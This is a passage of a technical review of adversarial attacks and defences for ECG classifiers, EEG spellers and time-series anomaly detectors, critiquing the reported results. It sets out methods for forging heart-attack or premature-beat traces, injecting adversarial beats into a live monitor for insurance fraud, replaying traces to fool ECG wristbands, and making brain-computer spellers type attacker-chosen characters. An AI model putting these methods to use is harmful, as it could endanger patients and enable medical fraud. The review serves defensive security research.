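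Wiedeman and Wang describe the attacks as covering all three networks in their account of the method, but as aimed at one network elsewhere. In either case, the attacks targeted the label and ignored the uncertainty score. An attacker who knew about the score could push all three networks towards the same wrong label, which would reduce their disagreement. Until somebody tests this, the 67% can be taken to apply only to attackers who do not know that the hospital refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

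### A forged heart attack

SAP calculates a new perturbation for each trace. Jia and Liao's attack, SCAR, looks for a universal perturbation that works on many patients' 12-lead recordings. People's heartbeats differ so much that Han and colleagues' limit of 10 microvolts did not work well for this purpose, so Jia and Liao allowed changes of up to 100 microvolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and up to 200 microvolts in the other five chest leads.

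The changes are visible, so they have to look like something a heart could produce. At each step, the attack removes frequencies above 15 hertz from the gradient and smooths it over about 50 milliseconds. It then adds a small multiple of the result to the perturbation and clips the perturbation to the limits. For comparison, Jia and Liao built a universal perturbation with DeepFool, an older method, and applied the same filters only at the end. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

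| Target | Filtered at the end | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network used to make the attack | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| ResNet, same data | 16.6 | 58.1 |
| Network combining convolution and a transformer, same data | 34.8 | 31.0 |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 data | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing data | 31.1 | 35.4 |

SCAR did much better on the ResNet, but the two methods were within five points of each other on the other targets. The evidence for filtering at every step therefore comes mainly from the ResNet.

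Any wrong label counted as a success for SCAR, but 90.2% of its successes produced the same one, "myocardial infarction" (heart attack). Jia and Liao attribute this to the perturbation raising the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Doctors also look for this rise, and under the guidelines they generally suspect a heart attack when it reaches about 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads. The thresholds are somewhat higher in some of the chest leads. SCAR's limits are close to these thresholds.

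This makes it unclear whether the forged traces are adversarial examples. The patient is still healthy, so the true label has not changed if it describes the patient's heart. If it describes what a competent reader would see in the trace, it may well have changed, in which case the network read the forged trace correctly. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by asking clinicians, who judged that almost every pair still belonged to the same class. Jia and Liao write that cardiologists found changes within the limits consistent with ST elevation, but do not report how many cardiologists took part or how often those cardiologists would have diagnosed a heart attack.

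The perturbation may also be less convincing than that assessment suggests. Its bumps are fixed in time, but hearts beat at different rates and the recordings start at different points in the beat, so the bumps cannot line up with every patient's ST segments. Jia and Liao do not describe aligning the recordings. On many traces, the bumps would fall where a doctor might see only a wandering baseline. The published close-up shows a convincing ST elevation, but it is a single example.

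If a forgery looks exactly like disease, no classifier can detect it from the trace alone. A doctor could compare it with an earlier trace, repeat the recording or order a blood test. Training a network to label such traces "healthy" might be dangerous, because the network could also learn to ignore real heart attacks.

### Robustness that did not carry over

Jia and Liao compared networks trained on SCAR examples, on PGD examples and on both. Training on SCAR gave no protection against PGD, with a robustness score of 2.98% compared with 4.1% for an undefended network. Training on PGD did protect against SCAR, with a score of 90.2%.

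This difference is plausibly because a network trained on one fixed perturbation only has to learn to ignore that pattern, while PGD produces a new pattern for every trace and every stage of training. Shao and colleagues' SAP training did protect against PGD, but SAP also calculates a new perturbation each time, and both attacks in their tests used the same small limit. Defenders therefore can't assume that a network that resists a realistic-looking attack will also resist a crude one.

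Jia and Liao recommend training on both kinds of example. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 71.2% and a robustness score of 90.2%. Ordinary robust accuracy should not be higher than clean accuracy, so the score must measure something else, perhaps the share of labels that the attack failed to change. A wrong label that stayed wrong would then count as a success. They do not report whether they recalculated the SCAR perturbation for each defended network. If they reused the original one, the 90.2% measures resistance to an old attack, like the first column of Shao and colleagues' results.

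They suggest that the combined training teaches the network to tell real disease from forgery, but they do not report what share of real heart attacks the network still detects, which is needed to support this claim.

### Reading only the heartbeat

*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) presents a defence based on how doctors read a trace. It divides its description of the trace into two parts, one for the heartbeat (the P wave, QRS complex and T wave) and one for the background. During training, the system combines one trace's heartbeat with another trace's background and learns to keep its description of the heartbeat unchanged. It also learns to describe a trace the same way before and after a one-step attack, a form of adversarial training that takes little compute.

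Jia and Liao tested CPR on PTB-XL, the 12-lead collection they had also used to develop SCAR. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a network's positive diagnoses that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| Defence | F1, unaltered | F1, under SAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the trace | 0.796 | 0.541 |
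| CardioDefense, which removes noise | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training was clearly the best defence and barely reduced performance on unaltered traces. Jia and Liao treat it as an ideal case because it trained on the same attack they used in the test, and they object to the amount of computation it needs. But the defender does that computation only once, during training. CPR's advantage over randomized smoothing matters more in practice, because CPR classifies each trace in one pass instead of averaging over many noisy copies.

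They also describe CPR as matching the certified robustness of randomized smoothing. The two methods scored the same under one attack, but only randomized smoothing can provide a certificate. CPR comes with a proof that its heartbeat description is unaffected by changes to the background. The proof uses a simplified linear model and does not cover changes to the heartbeat itself, which SAP also makes.

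The heartbeat mask did not help by itself. An ordinary network with the mask scored 0.533 under SAP, almost the same as the network without any defence. A simple version that separated the heartbeat from the background scored 0.608, and the full system scored 0.613 in the same comparison, so most of the gain seems to come from the separation. The improvement carried over to Chapman-Shaoxing recordings that the system had not trained on, where CPR scored 0.437 under attack and the undefended network scored 0.392.

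Jia and Liao do not describe an attack designed against CPR. An adaptive attacker would put the whole perturbation inside the heartbeat, the part of the trace CPR is meant to focus on, and might also try to disturb the step that locates the waves. Jia and Liao did not test CPR against SCAR either. They say SCAR forges a raised ST segment, which lies between the QRS complex and the T wave, so CPR could easily treat the forgery as part of the heartbeat.

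## False heartbeats injected into a working heart monitor

The attacks on heart traces described so far edit a finished recording. An attacker can also add a false signal to the real one as it travels from the electrodes to the monitor. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues did this to a volunteer's live heart trace in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021). They describe it as the first physical test of adversarial examples on ECGs. According to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!*, their journal article on the attack, *Adversarial Beats*, followed in January 2026.

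Other researchers had already fed false signals to heart sensors, though not to fool a neural network. HospiMedica's *Sensors in heart devices could hold security risks* describes a 2013 study in which researchers interfered with heart devices by radio, but only from about five centimetres away. *ECGadv* presents perturbations designed for live traces but tests them only in simulation, because the researchers lacked the equipment for a physical test. The simulation shifted each perturbation by random amounts and filtered it. Perturbations lasting 30 seconds succeeded 99.64% of the time, but shorter ones usually did much worse.

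### What a live signal adds to the problem

Ono and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that labels one heartbeat at a time. Software first filters the trace, looks for the QRS spikes, cuts the trace into single beats and rescales each beat to run from 0 to 1. The network then assigns each beat to one of five classes, including N (normal), S (a premature beat that starts in or near the heart's upper chambers) and V (a premature beat from the lower chambers).

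A live heartbeat is over before an attacker can calculate a change for it, so Ono and colleagues used a universal perturbation, a short signal that they called an adversarial beat. They made one version to turn any heartbeat into an S and another to turn any heartbeat into a V. Each is the signal a that maximises

E[ log P(t | b + T(a, s)) ] − λ · Σ M(f)·|F(a, f)|

In the first term, b is a random heartbeat from a public collection, T(a, s) places the adversarial beat a at a random position s within b, and P is the probability that the network assigns to the target class t. E is the average over these heartbeats and positions. In the second term, F(a, f) is the strength of frequency f in the adversarial beat, M(f) is 1 for frequencies that the monitor's filters remove and 0 for the rest, and λ is the penalty's weight.

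The average covers heartbeats of every class and every injection position, because the attacker cannot know what the next heartbeat will look like or time the injection exactly. Suppose a linear classifier has the weights (2, −1, 2, −1, 2), and its label flips if the score rises by 0.08. The attacker can inject two readings of up to 0.1 each. The pair (0.1, −0.1) adds 0.3 to the score if it starts at the first or third reading, but subtracts 0.3 if it starts at the second or fourth. The pair (0.1, 0.1) adds only 0.1, but that is enough to flip the label at every position. An attacker with perfect timing would choose the first pair. Averaged over all four positions, the first pair adds nothing and the second adds 0.1, so an attacker who cannot control the timing should choose the second.

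The monitor's filters keep frequencies between 0.5 and 50 hertz, which removes slow drift caused by the electrodes and most interference from power lines. The filters also remove anything the attacker injects outside that range, so the penalty pushes the adversarial beat into it.

The last obstacle is the software that separates the heartbeats. It can mistake a tall injected signal for another QRS spike, count a heartbeat that didn't occur and cut the trace in the wrong place. Ono and colleagues found that limiting the signal's height was the simplest remedy. They began with a limit close to the full height of a heartbeat and optimised the signal, then repeatedly lowered the limit and optimised again while the success rate stayed above a chosen threshold. When it fell below, they returned to the previous limit and tried a smaller reduction, stopping after five failures in a row. The final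 limits were 19% of a heartbeat's height for the S version and 40% for the V version.

### The test on a volunteer

The physical test used one healthy volunteer. The equipment recorded the volunteer's heartbeat for five seconds, worked out its rhythm, and injected adversarial beats at the same rhythm, scaled to fit the trace. Each trial lasted two minutes. Ono and colleagues ran ten trials with each version, making 40 injections per trial, and ten trials without injections.

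The table includes the 2026 result, as reported in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the journal article.

| Test | Target | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 2021 | S | 65.4% | Single heartbeats that the network labels S |
| Digital, 2021 | V | 56.2% | Single heartbeats that the network labels V |
| Physical, 2021 | S | About 5 in 40 (12%) | Extra S labels per trial, compared with no injection |
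| Physical, 2021 | V | About 3 in 40 (8%) | Extra V labels per trial, compared with no injection |
| Physical, 2026 | V | 42.1% | Chance of forging seven V beats in a minute |

The 65.4% depends partly on the 65% threshold that Ono and colleagues set for the S version, because their method shrinks the signal until it barely meets that threshold. A taller signal would probably have fooled the network more often, but would also have been more likely to confuse the software that separates the heartbeats.

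The attack succeeded much less often on the live trace. Ono and colleagues blame noise in the equipment and errors in matching the signal's length to each heartbeat. An injection that lands on a tall spike also raises the beat's highest point, so the rest of the beat shrinks when the software rescales the whole beat to run from 0 to 1.

The V result is the clearer of the two physical results from 2021, because the network labelled no beats as V without an injection. It wrongly labelled an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's roughly 150 beats as S even without injections, and that number rose to 16.4 with them.

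The V version also disturbed many beats without turning them into V. The published averages imply that the network labelled about 48 beats per trial as something other than normal, compared with about 12 without injection. Some of these may have been false beats, because the software counted about 161 beats per trial instead of 150, although the volunteer's heart may have been beating faster. If any abnormal label counts as a success, the attack may therefore have succeeded much more often than 8% of the time.

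### Did the attack improve by 2026?

The 42.1% cannot be compared directly with the earlier figures because it describes a minute of heartbeats instead of a single one. Seven V beats a minute add up to 10,080 a day. *PVC Variability and Impact on Meeting Expert Consensus Cutoffs* cites a 2014 expert consensus that suppressing premature ventricular beats may help patients who have at least 10,000 a day. This is presumably why the attackers aimed for seven a minute.

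How much the attack improved depends on the number of injections per minute, which the summary does not give. Suppose each injection succeeds independently. With 20 injections a minute, as in 2021, the attacker would need about 31% of them to succeed to reach seven V beats in 42.1% of minutes. With a signal injected into each of 75 heartbeats a minute, the attacker would need only about 8%, the same success rate as in 2021. The new figure could therefore reflect either a fourfold improvement in the adversarial beat or more frequent injections.

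Reaching the target in only some minutes may not be enough to fake a diagnosis, because doctors usually count these beats over 24 hours. In both cases above, the attacker would forge an average of about six V beats a minute, or just under 9,000 a day. A 2017 consensus instead sets the threshold at 15% of all heartbeats, or about 11 a minute at a heart rate of 75 beats a minute.

### Who would use it

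In 2021, Ono and colleagues considered patients, hospital staff, device manufacturers, and outside organisations such as insurers and pharmacies as possible attackers. A patient might hide an irregular rhythm to avoid paying for treatment, while a doctor might fake one to bill for unnecessary drugs. Ono and colleagues judged hospital staff the most likely attackers, because the attack requires access to the device and inside knowledge of the network. They expected a black-box attack, which lacks that knowledge, to be less effective.

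According to OwnYourAI, the 2026 article's main example is a patient who fakes frequent V beats to claim insurance for the heart muscle disease that such beats can cause. A patient has plenty of time alone with the monitor but is less likely than hospital staff to know how the network works.

The fraud also works only if nobody looks at the trace. Ono and colleagues acknowledged that their signals add prominent noise, which would make a specialist suspicious. Han and colleagues' smooth changes were much harder for clinicians to see. Even without an attack, the 2021 network reported false S beats in a healthy volunteer at a rate of more than 8,000 a day, so an insurer would have good reason to ask for a specialist's opinion.

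Anyone who can add a signal between the electrodes and the monitor can probably replace the whole trace. In *Broken Hearted*, Eberz, Patané and colleagues played stored heart traces into a wristband that identifies its wearer by heartbeat. An ordinary audio player was enough to do this. The wristband accepted 81% of the forgeries when the stored traces came from the wristband itself. It accepted 43% when they came from other devices, or 62% after the researchers adjusted those traces to resemble the wristband's own recordings.

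An attacker who replays a trace of real V beats should be able to fool any accurate classifier, and a cardiologist too, without knowing anything about the network. As a defence, *ECGadv* proposes comparing a new trace with the patient's earlier ones. This could expose a trace from somebody else, but it would not stop a patient from hiding an irregular rhythm by replaying their own healthy trace from an earlier day.

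The attacker could fake a disease by splicing short pieces of another person's trace into the patient's. *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie, 2025) describes networks trained to detect such splices in recordings of 54 people during activities such as sitting, walking and running. The best networks classified about 98% of four-second segments correctly when each forgery contained a single join, and more than 99.5% when it contained many short pieces. Accuracy in real use may be lower, because the same people probably appear in both the training and the test data. A segment that comes entirely from another person has no join to detect, so the system would need a separate identity check to catch it.

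Substitution therefore looks easier than an adversarial beat for most of these attackers. An adversarial beat makes more sense when an automatic system checks for splices and confirms the patient's identity, but nobody reads the traces. Even then, it is unclear whether the altered trace would pass those checks, since Deshpande and colleagues did not test their detectors on adversarial beats.

### Countermeasures without tests

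Ono and colleagues did not test a defence in 2021. OwnYourAI lists several that the later article proposes, but reports no test of them:

- software that looks for adversarial patterns or unusual signals
- checks that the trace is physically plausible
- an ensemble of different classifiers
- review by a cardiologist
- comparison with other measurements of the patient's body
- tamper-evident hardware and authentication of the signal

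Review by a cardiologist is the most promising of these defences against the 2021 attack, because the injected signals are easy to see. Authentication helps only if it begins at the electrodes, but the proof of origin that Han and colleagues proposed begins at the device, where the signal is already false.

### Forging what a brain-computer speller types

Some people with severe paralysis type with a speller that reads their electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, showed that small changes to this signal can make the speller type what an attacker wants. Like Ono and colleagues, they prepared fixed perturbations in advance.

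One target, the P300 speller, shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. When the row or column containing the user's chosen character flashes, the brain produces a distinctive response about 250 to 500 milliseconds later. The speller finds the row and the column with the strongest responses and types the character where they cross. To make the speller type a different character, the attacker adds a perturbation each time that character's row or column flashes.

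Zhang and colleagues built the perturbation from earlier recordings that did not contain the response. For each recording, they calculated the gradient that would make the classifier detect a response. They scaled the gradients to equal size and added them, then filtered the sum and kept the first 350 milliseconds.

With 15 flashes of each row and column, the speller normally typed the right character 91% of the time for one user and 93% for the other. Under attack, those rates fell to 4% and 5%, and the speller typed the attacker's character 95% and 91% of the time. The perturbation was about a tenth to a twentieth as strong as the EEG, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

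The other target was a speller with 40 characters that each flicker at a different frequency. The speller types the character whose frequency it detects in the EEG. Zhang and colleagues attacked it by adding a faint rhythm to the EEG at the frequency of the character they wanted. They tested the attack on the eight of 35 users for whom the speller normally worked best. It succeeded about 80% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 100% across users.

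These rates should be compared with Ono and colleagues' digital results, because Zhang and colleagues also added their perturbations to stored recordings. But even in a physical test, the P300 speller may be an easier target than a heart monitor. The speller controls when each row and column flashes, so an attacker with access to that timing does not have to predict it from the user's body. The attacker also gets many chances to influence each character. With five flashes instead of 15, the success rate fell to 83% for one user and 71% for the other.

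The P300 attack quickly became less effective when the perturbation arrived late, so Zhang and colleagues suggested hiding the timing of the flashes as a possible defence. They warned that an attacker might find a perturbation that depends less on timing. Averaging over random time shifts is one way to look for one. The attack on the flickering speller already tolerated delays fairly well.

A user would normally see the wrong letters on the screen and stop typing. But users with no other way to communicate could not explain what was wrong. Zhang and colleagues warned that if these users stopped responding, doctors might conclude that they were unable to communicate at all.

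## Anomaly detectors attacked by stretching and shifting time

An anomaly detector monitors a stream of measurements, such as a server's load or a spacecraft's telemetry, for unusual behaviour. It usually calculates an anomaly score for a short window of the stream and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. An attacker may want to keep a real fault's score below the threshold or push the score of harmless data above it.

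Most of the signal attacks described so far change the signal's height. An attacker can also delay, stretch or compress parts of it. A defence built on point-by-point distances may not cover such changes, but dynamic time warping (DTW) distance allows for them. Researchers first used DTW to attack ordinary classifiers and later to certify the robustness of anomaly detectors.

### Searching along one random alignment

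Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, looked for altered series that stay close to the original in DTW distance but may be far from it point by point. Using DTW distance directly in a gradient attack has two drawbacks. The attack must recompute the alignment with the smallest total distance after every step, which for a series of T values means filling in a table of T² cells. It also finds only one adversarial example per series, although many may exist.

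Their attack, DTW-AR, avoids both problems by choosing one alignment at random and keeping it:

1. The attacker draws a random alignment P. It must avoid the far corners of the table, where a few steps of one series would match a long stretch of the other.
2. Starting from the original series x, the attacker follows the gradient to lower the loss

L = max(S_other − S_target, −5) + 0.5·dist_P(x, x′) − 0.5·dist_diag(x, x′)

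3. After at most 5,000 steps, the attacker keeps the version with the lowest combined value of the two distance terms.

S_target is the network's raw score for the label the attacker wants, and S_other is the highest score of any other label. The first term stops falling once S_target exceeds S_other by 5. In the second term, dist_P adds up the differences between the values that P pairs. The third term is negative and uses dist_diag, the same sum without warping, so the loss falls as the point-by-point distance grows.

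The DTW distance is the smallest distance over all alignments of two series, so it can't exceed dist_P, the distance under a given alignment P. Keeping dist_P small therefore keeps the DTW distance small too. Calculating dist_P takes about T operations for series of length T, compared with about T² for the DTW distance.

Suppose an alignment allows the spike in the series (0, 0, 1, 0) to move one step earlier. Moving it gives (0, 1, 0, 0), for which dist_P is 0 and dist_diag is 2, so the two distance terms add up to −1. Erasing the spike gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Moving the spike therefore scores better under this attack, whereas erasing it would score better under an attack that minimises Euclidean distance.

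Changing the random alignment usually produces a different adversarial example. On five datasets, at least 87% of the examples made from the same series differed from all the others by more than the loosest threshold Belkhouja and colleagues tried.

### Defences trained for ordinary distances

The researchers trained their own classifiers on multivariate datasets from the UCR archive, in which each series has several channels. When the attacker had full knowledge of a convolutional network, DTW-AR made the network misclassify every series as whichever label the attacker chose. The researchers then gave the altered series to other networks that they had not queried beforehand. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an LSTM assigned the attacker's chosen label, for each way the defender had trained it.

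| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Success, ordinary training | Success, PGD training | Success, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26 | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| Epilepsy | 61 | 89 | 75 | 75 |
| ERing (hand gestures) | 74 | 98 | 91 | 91 |
| Heartbeat | 73 | 65 | 55 | 54 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 91 | 85 | 85 |

Adversarial training with FGSM or PGD lowered the attack's success rate by at most 14 percentage points here, and by at most 21 for a transformer. This training prepares a network for changed values at fixed times, and the third term of DTW-AR's loss pushes the attack away from such changes. When the researchers removed that term, the attack did worse against the adversarially trained networks, which supports this explanation.

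The success rates may still overstate how well the attack works. On AtrialFibrillation, the LSTM did worse than guessing among the three classes even on clean data, so fooling it shows little about the attack. The researchers also did not report the rates against a stated perturbation budget or ask anyone to judge the altered series. An attack that makes an unfamiliar network choose a particular wrong label 98% of the time may have turned some series into real members of that class.

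Belkhouja and colleagues argue that measuring perturbations with dynamic time warping (DTW) makes an attack less likely to change a series' true label. In the WISDM motion recordings, they found series from different classes within a Euclidean distance of 2, while the FGSM and PGD attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to fool the network on most series. But they also proved that every series within a given Euclidean distance is within the same DTW distance, since leaving time unwarped is one of the alignments DTW considers. Those pairs from different classes are therefore at least as close in DTW distance, so DTW protects the true label only if the attacker's budget is smaller.

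The researchers also used DTW-AR for adversarial training. The resulting networks classified 82% to 99% of DTW-AR examples correctly, compared with 20% to 52% for networks trained on randomly warped series. On AtrialFibrillation, accuracy was 82% under attack but 42% on clean data. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the test examples were probably made to fool the undefended network. If so, the results show that the trained networks resist those examples, but adaptive attacks remain untested.

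### Limits on statistics, and training over many alignments

The same group tried another way to define a small change. TSA-STAT, which Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) present in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limits how far a change may move summary statistics such as the mean, the standard deviation and the skewness. The attacker alters the series with a polynomial, usually of the form

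x′ₜ = aₜ + bₜ·xₜ + cₜ·xₜ²

and adjusts the coefficients by gradient. One set of coefficients can serve as a universal attack on many series. When the researchers tested their attacks on recurrent networks that the attack had not used, between about 6% and 89% succeeded, depending on the dataset.

These statistics do not depend on the order of the values. Sorting all the values of a heart trace from lowest to highest leaves its mean, standard deviation and skewness unchanged but destroys every heartbeat. Limits on these statistics therefore cannot ensure that the true label stays the same.

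Belkhouja and Doppa also offer a certificate for changes in a series' mean. At most, their proof supports a guarantee against raising or lowering a whole channel by a constant, because it compares random noise centred on zero with the same noise centred on another value. They describe the certificate as covering every altered series whose mean stays within the certified limit, but it cannot, because a flat line can have the same mean as any heart trace and a useful classifier must tell the two apart.

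The third method, RO-TS, is a defence. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, kept the usual structure of adversarial training but penalised the attacker with a distance related to DTW:

D(x, x′) = −ν · log Σ exp(−d_π(x, x′)/ν)

The sum runs over all alignments π, and d_π is the distance between the series under alignment π. The alignments with the smallest distances dominate the sum. As ν approaches zero, D approaches the DTW distance. Unlike DTW, D changes smoothly with the series, so training can follow its gradient. To save time, the method samples some alignments at each step and keeps a running average.

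RO-TS was usually more accurate than adversarial training with FGSM or PGD, both under Gaussian noise and under those two attacks. It also matched or beat a version that used Euclidean distance. The researchers did not test it against DTW-AR, the attack it seems best suited to resist.

### Smoothing an anomaly score

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) proposed what they describe as the first certified defence in dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. It adapts randomized smoothing to anomaly detectors and needs no retraining.

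The defender makes 1,000 copies of a window, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, then denoises and scores the copies. The window's new score is the median of these scores. A median works better here than a mean because anomaly scores have no upper limit. If five copies score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96, the mean is 20 but the median is 1.

Percentiles also lead to a guarantee. If an attacker changes the window by a Euclidean distance of at most r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original scores, namely

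Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the 84.1st percentile of a harmless window's scores is still below the alarm threshold, no change of Euclidean length up to 0.5 can cause a false alarm. For a window that does raise the alarm, the 15.9th percentile has to stay above the threshold. The certified Euclidean radius is the largest r that passes this test, using cautious estimates of the percentiles.

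### From a Euclidean radius to a DTW radius

A Euclidean radius does not cover a delayed signal. Liu and colleagues convert it to a dynamic time warping (DTW) radius using the Keogh lower bound, which is quick to compute and never exceeds the true DTW distance. Their version of DTW takes the square root of the summed squared differences between paired values, so it equals Euclidean distance when there is no warping. It also limits how many steps apart two paired values can be.

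If the limit is one step, the highest and lowest values within one step of each point form an envelope around the series. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the envelope contains only 0 at the first step and runs from 0 to 1 at the other three. Each value of an altered series must be paired with a value inside the envelope at that point, so the two values differ by at least the altered value's distance from the envelope. The lower bound is the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances.

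An altered series can move a long way without leaving the envelope. The series (0, 1, 0, 1) stays inside it throughout, so its lower bound is zero, yet it is √3, or about 1.73, away in Euclidean distance. This is R, the largest Euclidean distance that the bound allows warping to cover at no cost. In general, Δᵢ is the distance from the original value at step i to the farther edge of the envelope, and

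R = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

The certificate works only if the Euclidean radius r exceeds R. If r is smaller, some series inside the envelope lie beyond r, where smoothing gives no guarantee. The lower bound on their DTW distance is zero, so the certified DTW radius is also zero.

If r exceeds R, any series at a Euclidean distance greater than r must go outside the envelope at some point. The certified DTW radius e is the smallest amount by which such a series can go outside it. Any series within DTW distance e therefore lies within Euclidean distance r, where the smoothed score is safe.

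The method is conservative because the envelope treats each step separately. The true DTW distance between (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) is 1, not zero, because DTW must pair their last values, 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues suggest tighter lower bounds as future work.

### An error in the formula for the radius

For r greater than R, the theorem gives the certified DTW radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

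where M is the largest of the Δᵢ. The proof in the paper's appendix reaches this formula by assuming that the cheapest way to leave the envelope is to go to its edge at every step and put all the remaining change into the step where the envelope is widest. That is not the cheapest way.

For two steps with Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 1 and r = 2, R is √2. If only one value leaves the envelope, the two changes are 1 and 1.73. The second exceeds the envelope by 0.73, which matches the formula. If both values change by √2, the Euclidean distance is still 2, but each exceeds the envelope by only 0.41, and the combined length of the two excesses is 0.59. By the triangle inequality, the smallest possible combined length is always r − R, which is 0.59 here. The proof therefore supports a radius of r − R, but the published formula gives a larger one whenever more than one Δᵢ is above zero.

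The error can produce false guarantees. For example, if a 50-step series starts with two zeros and then alternates between 0.1 and 0, every Δᵢ is 0.1, so R is 0.707. If r is 0.76, the formula certifies a DTW radius of 0.196. An attacker could shift the alternating part by one step and make it swing between −0.01 and 0.11, leaving the first and last values unchanged. The new series is at most 0.07 away in DTW distance but 0.762 away in Euclidean distance, just outside r. A linear detector with its threshold just beyond r in that direction would change its output, although the formula certifies it against DTW changes almost three times as large.

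Replacing the formula with r − R repairs the certificate. This shrinks positive radii and leaves radii of zero unchanged. For windows of 50 steps, the published formula can give a radius up to about seven times the correct one, and the ratio is largest when r is only slightly larger than R. The certified radii in the experiments are therefore probably too large.

### How much the certificate covers

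Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including telemetry from a satellite and a Mars rover, measurements from 28 servers, and credit card records. They used windows of 50 steps, warping of up to four steps and noise of σ = 0.5. COUTA and DeepSVDDTS learn to map normal windows close together and give high scores to windows mapped far from them. TimesNet is a more general network that looks for repeating patterns of different lengths.

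The table gives averages over the eight datasets, calculated from the published results, with detection performance measured by the F1-score.

| Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Mean certified radius | Windows with a radius of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 37% |
| TimesNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 49% |
| DeepSVDDTS | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 24% |

Smoothing did not reduce average performance on clean data, but it changed some individual results substantially. The F1-score rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and fell in 11. COUTA improved from 0.67 to 0.95 on one dataset, while TimesNet fell from 0.78 to 0.55 on another.

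Between 0.1% and 89% of windows had a certified radius of zero, depending on the detector and dataset. The 0.1% was for COUTA on the credit card records, where the smoothed detector had an F1-score of 0.003. A certificate guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, so a detector that is almost always wrong can still have a certificate for nearly every window.

The stated settings rarely allow a useful certificate. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies agree, the 99.9% confidence level limits r to about 1.23. A single spike of height h, well away from the ends of the window, widens the envelope at nine steps and makes R equal to 3h. Any spike taller than about 0.41 therefore reduces the radius to zero, and this threshold is below the added noise's standard deviation of 0.5. Positive radii are possible mainly for windows in which the signal barely changes over neighbouring steps, and warping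 has little effect on those windows.

Some of the published radii do not fit these settings. The DTW radius cannot exceed r, yet the largest radii listed for DeepSVDDTS on three datasets are between 2.2 and 2.4. The error in the formula does not explain this, because the formula's result is also always below r. The researchers may have used different settings or estimated the percentiles less cautiously than they describe.

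More noise increases the radius but eventually harms detection. For COUTA on the server data, raising the noise level σ from 0.5 to 2 increased the mean radius from 0.08 to 0.46 and the share of windows with a positive radius from 78% to 95%. It also cut the F1-score from 0.62 to 0.32. Allowing warping of up to ten steps instead of four lowered the share of windows with a positive radius from 78% to 71%. The guarantee does not cover warping beyond the chosen limit.

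### Detection under a DTW attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with DTW-AR, using a DTW budget of 1. They compared their defence with ordinary randomized smoothing, which has a Euclidean certificate. The table shows F1-scores.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Euclidean certificate | DTW certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
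| Servers (SMD) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water (NIPS-TS-WATER) | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

UCR-1 comes from a collection made for anomaly detection, separate from the UCR classification archive. The headline improvement of 18.7% was on this dataset, and it is the difference in percentage points between the last two columns. On the other datasets, the improvement was between 7 and 11 points.

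Certification does not guarantee any of this protection, because COUTA's largest certified radius on these four datasets was 0.53, about half the attack budget. The mean radii were between 0.06 and 0.18.

The DTW certificate cannot have caused the improvement either, because the defender calculates it after the detector has classified the input. Liu and colleagues conclude that guarantees need to match DTW distance, but some other difference between the two defences must explain why they classified inputs differently. The median and the denoising step are more likely explanations. A fair test of the certificate would apply both certificates to the same smoothed detector and count the attacks each one covers.

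The smaller improvements may also be partly chance. The undefended COUTA detector had an F1-score of 0.675 on the server data in one experiment and 0.575 in another, a larger gap than the 7-point improvement on that dataset. On the Mars rover data, the defended detector scored 0.784 under attack but 0.706 without an attack in the earlier experiment. The researchers do not report how much the scores varied between repeated runs. They also do not describe averaging the attack's gradient over the random noise, which is how Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences on images.

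The F1-scores are also point-adjusted, so one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as detecting the whole stretch. An attacker who hides 99 of the 100 points in such a stretch may not lower the score at all. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, argue more generally that flawed evaluation makes it unclear which anomaly detectors work best.

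Another approach is to undo the warping before scoring the window. *Warping Resilient Robust Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series* (S and Bhadra, 2025) presents a detector that first learns to remove timing distortions. On five datasets, its F1-score was up to 7% higher than that of the best of eight other methods, but this measures detection and does not provide a certificate of robustness.

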